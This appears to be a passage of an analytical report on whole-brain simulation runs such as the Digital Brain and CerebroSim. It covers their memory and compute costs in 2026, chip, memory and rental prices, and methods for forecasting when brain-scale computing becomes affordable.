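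The 2012 run on IBM's Sequoia simulated six times as many neurons as a human brain has, but only about 260 synapses per neuron. It used 1.5 petabytes of memory to simulate the design of TrueNorth, an IBM chip loosely modeled on the brain. The researchers wrote that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain, according to KurzweilAI's *human-scale neural network simulation*.

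The K computer run tested how far general-purpose brain simulation software could go. Medical Design Briefs' *supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation* reports that the network was 1% the size of the brain's and that one second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate. DV Hardware reports that the simulation used about a petabyte of memory, which is nearly 100 bytes per synapse, six times what Modha had allowed. The computer drew 9.89 megawatts, according to Gizmodo's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity*, so each simulated second used about 6.6 megawatt-hours of electricity.

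Software of this kind also needed more memory per processor as the simulated network grew. A processor that receives a spike has to check whether it holds any of the sending neuron's targets. In R&D World, Markus Diesmann, one of the leaders of the K computer project, explains that doing this efficiently took one bit on every processor for every neuron in the network. With 86 billion neurons, that is almost 11 gigabytes per processor before the program stores any synapses. Diesmann said that a human-scale network would need 100 times as much memory per processor as the supercomputers of the time had.

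Researchers at RIKEN, the Japanese institute that hosts the K computer's successor, Fugaku, reduced communication between nodes, the individual computers in a supercomputer, by assigning each one a compact tile of simulated brain tissue. Most connections in the cortex are short, so most spikes stay on the same node or go to a neighboring one. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a run with 6.04 billion neurons, over a third of the number in the human cortex, and predicts that the exascale machines of the 2020s would be able to simulate a whole brain. By 2022, RIKEN had used this software to simulate 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses.

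### The Digital Brain and its missing synapses

Fudan University in Shanghai produced the first simulation with as many neurons as a human brain and a slowdown factor in the tens. Lu, Du and colleagues describe it in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, published in a journal in 2024). One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds at 30 times a second. The number of spikes more than quadrupled but the computing time less than doubled, so a large part of that time doesn't depend on how active the brain is.

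Each graphics chip had 16 gigabytes of memory, which it could read at a terabyte per second, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). Together the chips held 224 terabytes, or under 5 bytes per synapse, which is very little space for a synapse's target and weight. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses.

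The Fudan team also gave the model fewer synapses than a real brain has. Neurons in the cortex received 1,000 inputs on average, though a real neuron can have as many as 10,000. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains 69 billion of the model's 86 billion neurons, and these received only 100 inputs on average. Lu and colleagues attribute the low numbers to limited memory and communication bandwidth. Multiplying those averages by the number of neurons in each region gives 23.9 trillion synapses, exactly half the reported total, so the total may count each connection twice.

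Much of the engineering went into getting spikes from one chip to another. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022), by the same team, describes two methods. The first places heavily connected neurons on the same chip. The second arranges the chips in groups and sends spikes bound for another group through a single chip that forwards them. This cut traffic on the busiest links by up to half compared with filling the chips one after another.

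Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, estimate that the run included about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine. They conclude that today's largest supercomputers are roughly powerful enough to model every synapse. That is true only if the simulation runs tens of times slower than a brain. Wang and Aimone would ideally like simulations to run much faster than a brain, because many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. At 65 times slower than a brain, simulating one month would take more than five years.

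### A mouse cortex in much finer detail

The 2025 mouse simulation had about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the Digital Brain but modeled each one in far more detail. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), it covered 86 connected brain regions and used experimental data on cell types and wiring. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron was a tree of hundreds of compartments, and that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. This one ran 32 times slower than real time.

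The mouse simulation's sustained speed gives a rough check on estimates of how much computation a detailed brain model needs. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, cite an estimate of 7.31 petaflop/s for the run on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, about 2% of what those nodes can sustain on the Linpack test. The simulation took 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, so each neuron needed about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per simulated second, although the speed and the slowdown factor may come from slightly different runs. A human brain with 86 billion such neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, which is close to the lower reading of the 2008 roadmap's total for electrophysiology.

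Arkhipov also said that a simulation of a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. Whether a simulation fits depends mainly on memory. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours.

With neurons this detailed, arithmetic becomes a larger part of the work. Wang and Aimone think that adding dendrites and learning could eventually make neurons, rather than synapses, the main computing load. Better memory and links would then help less than they do for simple spiking models, and the total load would be much higher.

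### CerebroSim

CerebroSim, from Sun Yat-sen University in China, is the largest of the recent runs. It has the same number of neurons as the Digital Brain and about twice as many synapses, and it includes the time spikes take to travel. It ran on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes in 2026.

Each node has a peak speed of about 120.6 teraflop/s for 64-bit numbers, so the nodes together have a peak of about 2.2 exaflop/s. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, or 1.1% of that peak. LineShine reaches a similarly low share of its peak on HPCG, a memory-heavy benchmark.

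The figure is so low because memory can't supply data fast enough to keep the node's arithmetic units busy. A node can read about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, as in Modha's budget, that is 5 × 10^11 synapses per second. Two operations on each would come to 10^12 operations per second, under 1% of the node's peak. The close match with the measured 1.1% is partly luck, because CerebroSim also updates neurons and stores its synapses differently. Still, faster arithmetic units alone would not speed up the processing of synapses.

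CerebroSim needed at least 4,608 nodes to run. Each node has 576 gigabytes of memory, 64 fast and 512 ordinary, so the smallest workable configuration had about 2.65 petabytes. That is up to 27 bytes per synapse, including everything else the program stores. In the emulation report, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron in a mouse brain. The same allowance for the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives a similar total, 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. If a human brain has 10^15 synapses instead of 10^14, simulating it would take about ten times as much memory as CerebroSim needed, or five times as much as El Capitan has.

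On paper, a buyer could match CerebroSim's sustained speed with eleven of Nvidia's B300 chips running at their 16-bit peak. But each chip has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the buyer would need about 9,200 of them to hold the model. LineShine keeps most of its data in ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower. A small actor would have to do the same and wait longer for results.

Feng and colleagues do not report a slowdown factor. They say the main phase took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds to compute, but not how much brain activity it simulated. If it simulated one second, the slowdown factor was about 2,900, worse than the K computer's. If it simulated a minute, the factor was about 50, slightly better than the Digital Brain's. CerebroSim is therefore evidence that a machine can hold and run 100 trillion simple synapses, but not that it can run them quickly.

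The run shows that software can keep the links from becoming the limit. Supercomputer networks work best with messages of 4 to 8 kilobytes, but CerebroSim's spike messages averaged 357 bytes. Sent one at a time, they would use about 4% of a link's capacity, so the program bundles messages going in the same direction and passes them on in several hops. Spikes also travel slowly in the brain. A simulated spike takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the network can deliver it while the processors work on the steps in between. These methods made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software. Quadrupling the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made it almost four times as fast.

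### Recreating synapses instead of storing them

A computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If a model's synapses are random draws that never change, the program can discard them and recreate them from the seed each time a neuron fires. CerebroSim has this option, which reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on 144 nodes covering 0.78% of the brain's regions. A less drastic method, which addresses the problem Diesmann described, kept the synapses but dropped index entries for neurons with no targets on a given processor. It reduced memory use to 65%.

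Recreating synapses takes extra arithmetic, but a machine running at 1% of its peak speed has spare capacity, and Feng and colleagues found almost no effect on the running time. Small actors can use the same method. Golosio and colleagues note that GeNN, a program for graphics chips, simulates millions of neurons on a single chip this way. Their own software stores every synapse, so it fits far fewer neurons on each chip. A model of 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, needed 32 older graphics chips or at least 8 newer ones with 64 gigabytes each. On the older chips it ran about 15 times slower than real time.

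Regenerating synapses from a seed doesn't work when individual synapses matter. After learning, a synapse's weight depends on its history, so a seed can't reproduce that weight. A seed also can't reproduce wiring scanned from a real brain.

### Event-driven updates

Modha's program and CerebroSim both save arithmetic by updating synapses only when spikes arrive, while updating their neurons at regular intervals.

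A program can go further and update neurons only when something reaches them. Sandberg and Bostrom compare the costs of the two designs, for N neurons that each have p synapses and fire F times a second:

**regular neuron updates: cU × N / dt + cP × F × N × p**

**event-driven neuron updates: (cU + cS + cQ) × F × N × p**

Here dt is the time step, cU is the computation needed to update a neuron, and cP is the computation needed to pass on a spike. The event-driven program also has to work out when the neuron will next fire (cS) and keep spikes in a queue (cQ). If each neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires once per second, it receives a spike about as often as a clock-driven program with steps of 0.1 milliseconds updates it. Both designs then need about 10,000 updates per neuron per second, and the queue is extra work. With 1,000 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second, the event-driven program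 would need only 100 updates.

Neither design reduces the memory needed, because any synapse may be used at any moment. Waiting for spikes also makes processors read synapses scattered around the memory, which is much slower than reading data stored in sequence.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips address the memory wall in hardware by putting small amounts of memory next to many simple processors, which shortens the distance data travels. The processors do work only when spikes arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues list IBM's TrueNorth of 2014, with 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses per chip, and Intel's Hala Point of 2024, a system at Sandia National Laboratories with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

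It would take 75 Hala Points to match the human brain's neuron count but about 780 to match CerebroSim's synapse count, because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron. Memory placed next to a processor takes up chip area, which limits how many synapses these designs can hold. Lu and colleagues add that the brain's uneven long-range connections are hard to fit onto such systems. Wang and Aimone are more hopeful, suggesting that neuromorphic hardware may suit varied and detailed brain models better than graphics chips, which work best when every unit does the same thing.

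### Why these runs are not emulations

The wiring in the two largest recent human models comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and estimates how strongly they are connected. CerebroSim has about 20,000 voxels, with an average of 4.3 million neurons in each. The scan does not show which individual neurons connect to each other, so the program draws those connections at random to fit the overall pattern.

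A network like this can produce realistic rhythms. But a person's memories and skills depend on particular synapses and their strengths, which randomly drawn connections don't reproduce. Zanichelli and colleagues put artificial connections and fixed synapses at the "pure simulation" end of their scale, and a verified wiring map with fully changeable connections at the other. Sandberg and Bostrom compare even a faithful copy whose synapses are fixed to a severely confused mind that can't form new memories. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they think the biological evidence is too weak to determine the learning rules for a whole brain.

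Matching brain scans isn't strong evidence that a model is right at the level of neurons. The Digital Brain is based on scans of one of its authors. After fitting, its simulated blood-oxygen signal, which is what functional MRI measures, had an average correlation of 0.93 with his measured signal at rest. But the researchers fitted a network of only 200 million neurons, with 100 synapses each, then drew the full-size network from the same statistics. If a model 430 times smaller can match the scans, the match is little evidence about the other 99.8% of the neurons. When the author rated pictures, the correlation across the brain averaged only 0.53, even though the researchers had fed the measured signal from his visual cortex into the model.

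Turning such a model into an emulation would also take more memory. The program would have to store every synapse, and each 32-bit number stored per synapse, such as a record of recent activity for learning, would add 0.4 petabytes for 10^14 synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a handful of such numbers to cover most of what synapses do, though they considered this unsettled.

### Forecasts for whole-brain simulation

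*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025) extrapolates trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, wiring maps and recordings of brain activity. Igarashi, who worked on both the RIKEN simulations and the mouse cortex run, expects a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later.

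His date for a human brain simulation must refer to more than matching the number of neurons, because the Digital Brain had already run with 86 billion. He writes that nobody had simulated a whole human brain by 2024, and he blames a lack of measurements as well as a lack of computing power. CerebroSim probably wouldn't meet his standard either.

Neuroscientists surveyed about emulation gave much later dates. In *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of a mouse emulation by about 2065 and a human one by about 2125, with a 10% chance of a human one by 2075. The mouse date is about 30 years later than Igarashi's. Pessimism may explain part of the gap, but emulation is also harder than simulation.

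## What it costs today to buy, rent and power the hardware

Chips sold at the end of 2025 averaged 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, according to Epoch AI, or about 8.75 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second per dollar. Dividing a brain's requirement in 16-bit operations per second by the second figure gives the price of the chips alone. The columns to the right of that price in the table add other costs.

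| Operations per second | What they might be enough for | Chips at peak speed | Complete racks at peak speed | Racks, if the program sustains a third of peak | Racks, if it sustains 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Matching the brain's abilities (Carlsmith) | $11,000 | $19,000 | $56,000 | $1.9 million |
| 10^18 | Spiking neurons (2008 roadmap) | $11 million | $19 million | $56 million | $1.9 billion |
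| 10^19 | Human brain emulation (2025 report) | $114 million | $185 million | $560 million | $19 billion |
| 10^22 | Electrophysiology (2008 roadmap) | $114 billion | $185 billion | $560 billion | $19 trillion |

The chips for the bottom row would cost slightly more than the $111 billion that all buyers in Epoch AI's data spent in the second half of 2025.

The rack prices are based on one second-hand figure. Trendflows, a technology website, repeats industry reports that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked chips, costs about $3 million. If each chip performs 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, as the closely related B200 does, each 10^15 operations per second costs about $18,500. That is about 60% more than the chip price. Counting the newest chips at their true 16-bit speed, which bit-operations overstate, raises the cost by about 25%. Servers, cables and switches add roughly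 a further 30%. An older Nvidia server, the eight-chip DGX H100, has a similar mark-up over the price of its chips. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* (2026) prices the server at $400,000 or more, and its eight chips at $280,000 to $320,000.

A small actor can't get the rack's price per operation, because one rack costs three times the largest small-actor budget. An H100, which peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, works out at $50,000 when bought as part of a DGX. Putting a single H100 card in an ordinary server is cheaper. Cards sold for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026).

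Low utilization can raise the cost more than any of these mark-ups. CerebroSim, the largest recent brain simulation, sustained about 1% of its machine's peak speed. At that utilization, sustaining 10^18 operations per second would require racks costing $1.9 billion. An AI program that mostly multiplies matrices should sustain a much larger share of the peak.

Racks include their internal links but not the network between racks. In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) put networking equipment at about $10 per gigabit per second and warned that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication. Modha's inputs for the human cortex imply almost 12 petabytes of traffic per second, which would cost about $930 million at that price. A program can greatly reduce this traffic by sending each spike only once to each chip that holds any of its targets.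 Running the simulation 50 times slower than real time would also cut the bandwidth needed to a fiftieth, reducing the $930 million to $19 million.

### Enough memory for every synapse

CerebroSim needed a machine with about 2.65 petabytes of memory. The price of that much memory depends on the type and the buyer.

| Kind of memory | Price per gigabyte | Price of 2.65 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory (HBM3E), on contract | $12 | $32 million |
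| Newer fast memory (HBM4), reported asking price for 2027 | about $36 | $95 million |
| Fast memory, bought as racks of AI chips | $222 | $590 million |
| Ordinary memory (DDR5), desktop modules | $18 | $49 million |
| Ordinary memory (DDR5), 256-gigabyte server modules | $74 | $197 million |

Only chipmakers pay the first two prices. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) reports that Samsung charges about $1.50 per gigabit for HBM3E and has asked for more than $4 for HBM4. Other buyers get fast memory only as part of an AI chip. A GB200 rack has 13.5 terabytes of it, so 2.65 petabytes would take 196 racks. Their processors would have a combined peak of about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, 30 times the roadmap's requirement for spiking neurons, but would be idle most of the time for lack of data.

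With ordinary memory, the buyer pays for fewer idle processors. A 256-gigabyte server module costs around $19,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron announces 512GB DDR5-9200 memory modules with 16W power draw*. Desktop memory is much cheaper, with a median of $18.43 per gigabyte in MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker*, but large servers generally can't use it.

A small firm that spent $1 million on server modules alone would get about 13.5 terabytes of memory, or 0.5% of what CerebroSim needed. With the same amount of memory per neuron, that would hold about 440 million neurons, roughly six times as many as a mouse has.

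### How the AI boom raised memory prices

MemRadar's tracker shows the price of one 64-gigabyte desktop memory kit rising from $131 in May 2025 to $1,245 in October 2026. In the 2008 roadmap, the memory a dollar bought grew tenfold every 4.8 years, so this rise undid almost five years of progress at that pace.

Large customers buy on contract, and their prices rose too. The research firm TrendForce tracks quarterly price changes for ordinary memory. Prices rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026) gives further rises of 90–95%, 58–63% and 13–18% in the first three quarters of 2026. TrendForce expects another 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Multiplied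 together, these increases would bring contract prices to 5.4 to 6.5 times their level in the third quarter of 2025.

AI raises the price of ordinary memory in two ways. Cloud companies have been buying general-purpose servers, which need ordinary memory, as well as AI servers. Manufacturers also make fast and ordinary memory from the same supply of wafers. Raghu Sreeramaneni, a memory designer at Micron, told a conference in August 2026 that fast memory takes about three times the wafer area for the same capacity. A manufacturer that switches wafers to fast memory therefore gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for every gigabyte of fast memory it gains.

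Tom's Hardware puts the price of fast memory at about five times that of ordinary memory per bit, but this ratio is probably out of date. At that ratio, a wafer of fast memory would bring in more revenue than a wafer of ordinary memory, even though fast memory takes up more area per bit. TrendForce found, however, that ordinary memory sold as 64-gigabyte server modules had overtaken fast memory in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026. Fast memory is sold on longer contracts, which had delayed its price rises, and TrendForce now forecasts an average increase of 121% in 2027.

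Small buyers have less protection from rising prices. UDN reports that nearly half of memory purchases are now covered by long-term agreements with price ceilings, which a laboratory buying a few modules is unlikely to get. Micron has closed Crucial, its consumer brand, to concentrate on larger customers, according to Engadget's *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* (2026). Engadget found the cheapest 32-gigabyte kit of a common type at $454 in mid-October. Tom's Hardware's *The lowest priced RAM in 2026* (2026) listed a lowest price of $430 in late November, though Black Friday sales may explain the drop.

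### What Nvidia keeps

Memory is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that each B200 contains $2,900 of fast memory and $900 of processor silicon. Packaging, which joins the two, adds $1,100, and packages that fail their tests add about $1,000. Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000 to $40,000, so its gross margin on each one, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 80%.

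Several inputs to this estimate are uncertain, such as Epoch AI's assumption that between 40% and 70% of the processor dies work. The production cost also leaves out research and software. But even if the true cost were $10,000, the margin would be at least two thirds. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. That figure is probably lower because Nvidia earns less on the servers and racks around its chips.

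Enough B200s to perform 10^18 operations per second cost $2.8 million to make, and Nvidia sells them for $13 million to $18 million. Companies that design their own chips pay something in between. On Epoch AI's figures, Google pays its manufacturing partners about $4.4 million for the same speed in TPU v6e chips. A small actor can't do this, because only very large orders recover the cost of designing a chip and making its photomasks. If it rents TPUs, the rent includes Google's margin.

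Google and its partner Broadcom recently began selling TPUs to outside customers, which could eventually force Nvidia to cut its prices. For now, Nvidia expects to raise them. It is absorbing higher component costs on existing orders and plans new prices for its next financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If the B200's memory cost as much as Samsung is asking for HBM4, each chip would cost about $4,000 more to make, or 10 to 13% of its selling price.

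### Renting

The price of renting an H100 fell for two years before it rose again. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows a drop from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. From February to April, SemiAnalysis's list showed no H100s available to customers without a contract.

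Between January and October 2026, rents rose by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, compared with 35% for the older H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The rent for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that a small laboratory might use, rose by about 65%. Over a longer period, only the oldest chips got cheaper. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised price for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, though the mix of listings may have changed.

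Renting computing hardware and buying memory for it both became more expensive for small buyers in 2026, but an H100 still rents for less than half its late-2023 price.

The table uses rents for November 28, 2026, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last two columns divide each chip's rent by its peak 16-bit speed and by its memory.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Rent per hour for 10^15 operations per second | Rent per hour for 100 gigabytes of fast memory |
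|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $2.95 | $3.69 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $6.88 | $4.88 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $4.23 | $4.96 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $4.82 | $3.77 |

The H100, released in 2022, is the cheapest on both measures. But a large model needs more H100s than B300s, so more data has to move between chips.

Spheron found H100s renting for between $2.20 and $12.29 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals averaged $2.74 in October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The comparison of renting and buying below uses a price of $2.95.

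| | 10^15 operations per second | 10^18 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for an hour | $3 | $3,000 |
| Rent for a day | $71 | $71,000 |
| Rent for a year | $26,000 | $26 million |
| Buy a complete system | $50,000 | $19 million |

Buying an H100 as part of a DGX breaks even with renting after about 17,000 hours, or nearly two years of continuous use, before counting electricity and staff. If the machine lasts six years, the buyer has to use it about a third of the time to break even. By the same calculation, a buyer who can afford whole racks breaks even after only 4,400 hours, or six months, at the B200's current rent. The $3 million rack price may predate the recent increases, but large buyers probably still gain more from owning.

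A small actor that needs a machine only briefly can rent one it could not afford to buy. Renting 10^15 operations per second for two weeks costs $1,000, and renting 10^18 for the same period costs $1 million. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single graphics chip can already simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, so such a simulation may cost a few dollars an hour.

A human-scale simulation costs more because it needs more memory. Renting the roughly 9,200 B300s that could hold CerebroSim would cost about $100,000 an hour, so a firm with $1 million could afford ten hours. At the Digital Brain's speed, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, that would be enough to simulate five to nine minutes of brain activity. Buying the same amount of fast memory in racks would cost about 590 times as much as the ten-hour rental.

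The obstacle would be finding 9,200 linked chips for ten hours. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November 2026, the first drop for many contracts. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents such chips, said prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and rising for large, well-connected blocks. A program that recreates its synapses from a seed might fit on about 2,000 chips, if the saving in CerebroSim's small test held at full scale. But it would still need a good network, and it would run more slowly on fewer chips.

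### The electricity bill

The table assumes the B300's peak efficiency of about 5 × 10^-13 joules per operation, continuous use and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its figures cover only the chips, so servers and cooling would add to them.

| Operations per second | Power | Multiple of the brain's 20 watts | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 500 watts | 25 | $440 |
| 10^18 | 500 kilowatts | 25,000 | $440,000 |
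| 10^19 | 5 megawatts | 250,000 | $4.4 million |
| 10^22 | 5 gigawatts | 250 million | $4.4 billion |

At the same electricity price, a living brain's 20 watts would cost about $18 a year. An H100 is less efficient than a B300, drawing 700 watts for 10^15 operations per second, according to the website Dataku. Powering it for a year costs about $610, which is only about 2% of a year's rent.

For owners, too, the hardware costs much more than the power. A year of electricity for 10^18 operations per second costs about 2% as much as the racks. The 9,200 B300s that could hold CerebroSim would draw up to 10 megawatts, which would cost $8.9 million a year.

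Ordinary memory needs much less power. Micron's 128-gigabyte server modules use about 11 watts each, so 2.65 petabytes of them would draw around 230 kilowatts and cost $200,000 a year to run. The 512-gigabyte modules that Micron plans to produce from late 2027 use 16 watts each, which would cut the yearly cost to about $73,000.

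## How far the price trend can be extrapolated

The doubling times given so far describe past trends. To predict when a brain-scale computer will become affordable, a forecaster has to assume that one of these trends will continue. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption on dozens of technologies besides computers.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law instead holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936, based on figures for airplanes.

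**Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−mt)**

**Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)**

Here t is time in years, x is cumulative production, and the other letters are constants that a forecaster estimates from past data.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested each formula by hindcasting, which means fitting it only to data from before a past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

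The two laws nearly tie because production of nearly all 62 technologies grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g while cost falls at a rate m, both laws describe the same data, with w = m/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, showed that with perfectly steady growth the two laws even have the same expected forecast error. Wright's law can do better only if production has grown unevenly, and it also needs a forecast of future production. Researchers still compare the two laws, as *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) does for solar power by testing three versions of Wright's law and one of Moore's.

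The two laws could soon predict different prices for AI chips. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on these chips rose from under $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Another increase by the same factor would take it to almost $1 trillion a quarter, so growth will probably slow. Prices would then fall more slowly under Wright's law but would be unaffected under Moore's law.

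Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year and performance per dollar 49% a year. If capacity is a fair stand-in for cumulative production, w is roughly 0.42, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price of computing by about a quarter. If cumulative production slowed to doubling every two years, performance per dollar would grow by roughly 16% a year and take about 4.8 years to double, instead of 1.7.

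This calculation assumes that production causes prices to fall. Lafond and colleagues point out that falling prices can also increase production, because cheaper products sell more. They also cite research in which costs kept falling exponentially even though experience had not grown exponentially. The calculation is still a good reason to take a five-year doubling time seriously.

### How fast forecast errors grow

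A trend line gives a single date with no indication of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that also forecasts its own error. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant μ, which is the trend, plus a random shock. A good or bad year shifts every later year too, since nothing pulls the cost back to the old line. If the shocks are independent, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead is:

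**K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from estimating the trend from limited data, and it is the larger of the two once the forecast covers more years than the data.

Farmer and Lafond checked the model with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors turned out to be about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. They added a parameter θ for this correlation, which gives:

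**K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)**

A value of 0.63 for θ matched the forecast errors at nearly every horizon. Beyond 11 years, progress appeared somewhat slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

Applying the model to computing requires a trend, a shock size and a length of record. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* supplies the trend and the record. The MIT researchers found that between 2007 and 2025, the 16-bit speed of each year's best Nvidia data-center chip grew 68.7% a year while its price rose 22.7% a year. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 37% a year and doubled every 2.2 years. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies are also more erratic, with the shock size K averaging about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. That gives 0.26 here, close to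 the 0.24 they measured for transistors.

| Speed per dollar, as a multiple of today's | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 23 | 545 |
| 90% range with independent shocks | 4 to 126 | 34 to 8,700 |
| 90% range with correlated shocks | 2.5 to 220 | 13 to 23,000 |

With correlated shocks, the ten-year forecast could be too high or too low by a factor of almost ten, and the twenty-year forecast by a factor of more than 40. This means prices could reach the forecast level about 7 years earlier or later than the ten-year forecast predicts, and about 12 years earlier or later than the twenty-year forecast predicts.

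A long forecast is much less certain when it rests on a short record. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years comes from three years of data, and using only three yearly changes would more than triple the variance of a twenty-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they used longer records, up to 16 years, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. The slower 2.2-year trend is the better starting point for long forecasts because it rests on a longer record.

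### Curves that level off

Exponential growth can't continue forever, so some forecasters fit an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. But the data give very little indication of where a curve will flatten until it has begun to. Sandberg's 2014 model shows the effect of this uncertainty by fitting S-curves to random samples of historical data on computing per dollar. He took each curve's value for 2100, by which time nearly all of them had flattened.

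| Data | Median for 2100, per dollar | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee | 7.7 × 10^20 million instructions per second | 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 |
| Nordhaus | 6.4 × 10^8 million standard operations per second | 77,000 to 4.9 × 10^18 |

The two datasets describe the same history of computing but use different units. Sandberg and Bostrom equate one of Nordhaus's standard operations with about 20 additions of 32-bit numbers. If each addition counts as one instruction, the second median rises to about 1.3 × 10^10 million instructions per second, still 60 billion times lower than the first.

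The top of the first interval, 3 × 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar, is physically absurd. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer storing each bit in a single atom could perform at most about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. A dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of such a computer to reach that figure. His method measures how loosely the data constrain the curve and does not account for physical limits.

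He also tried a plain exponential, which gave later dates than the S-curves even though it never flattens. The median date for the first human brain emulation moved from 2064 to 2115, because a constant growth rate fitted to the whole record misses the faster growth at its end. The middle half of the dates ran from 2101 to 2129, compared with 2053 to 2080 for the S-curves. These ranges don't overlap, so neither reflects how much the date depends on the choice of curve.

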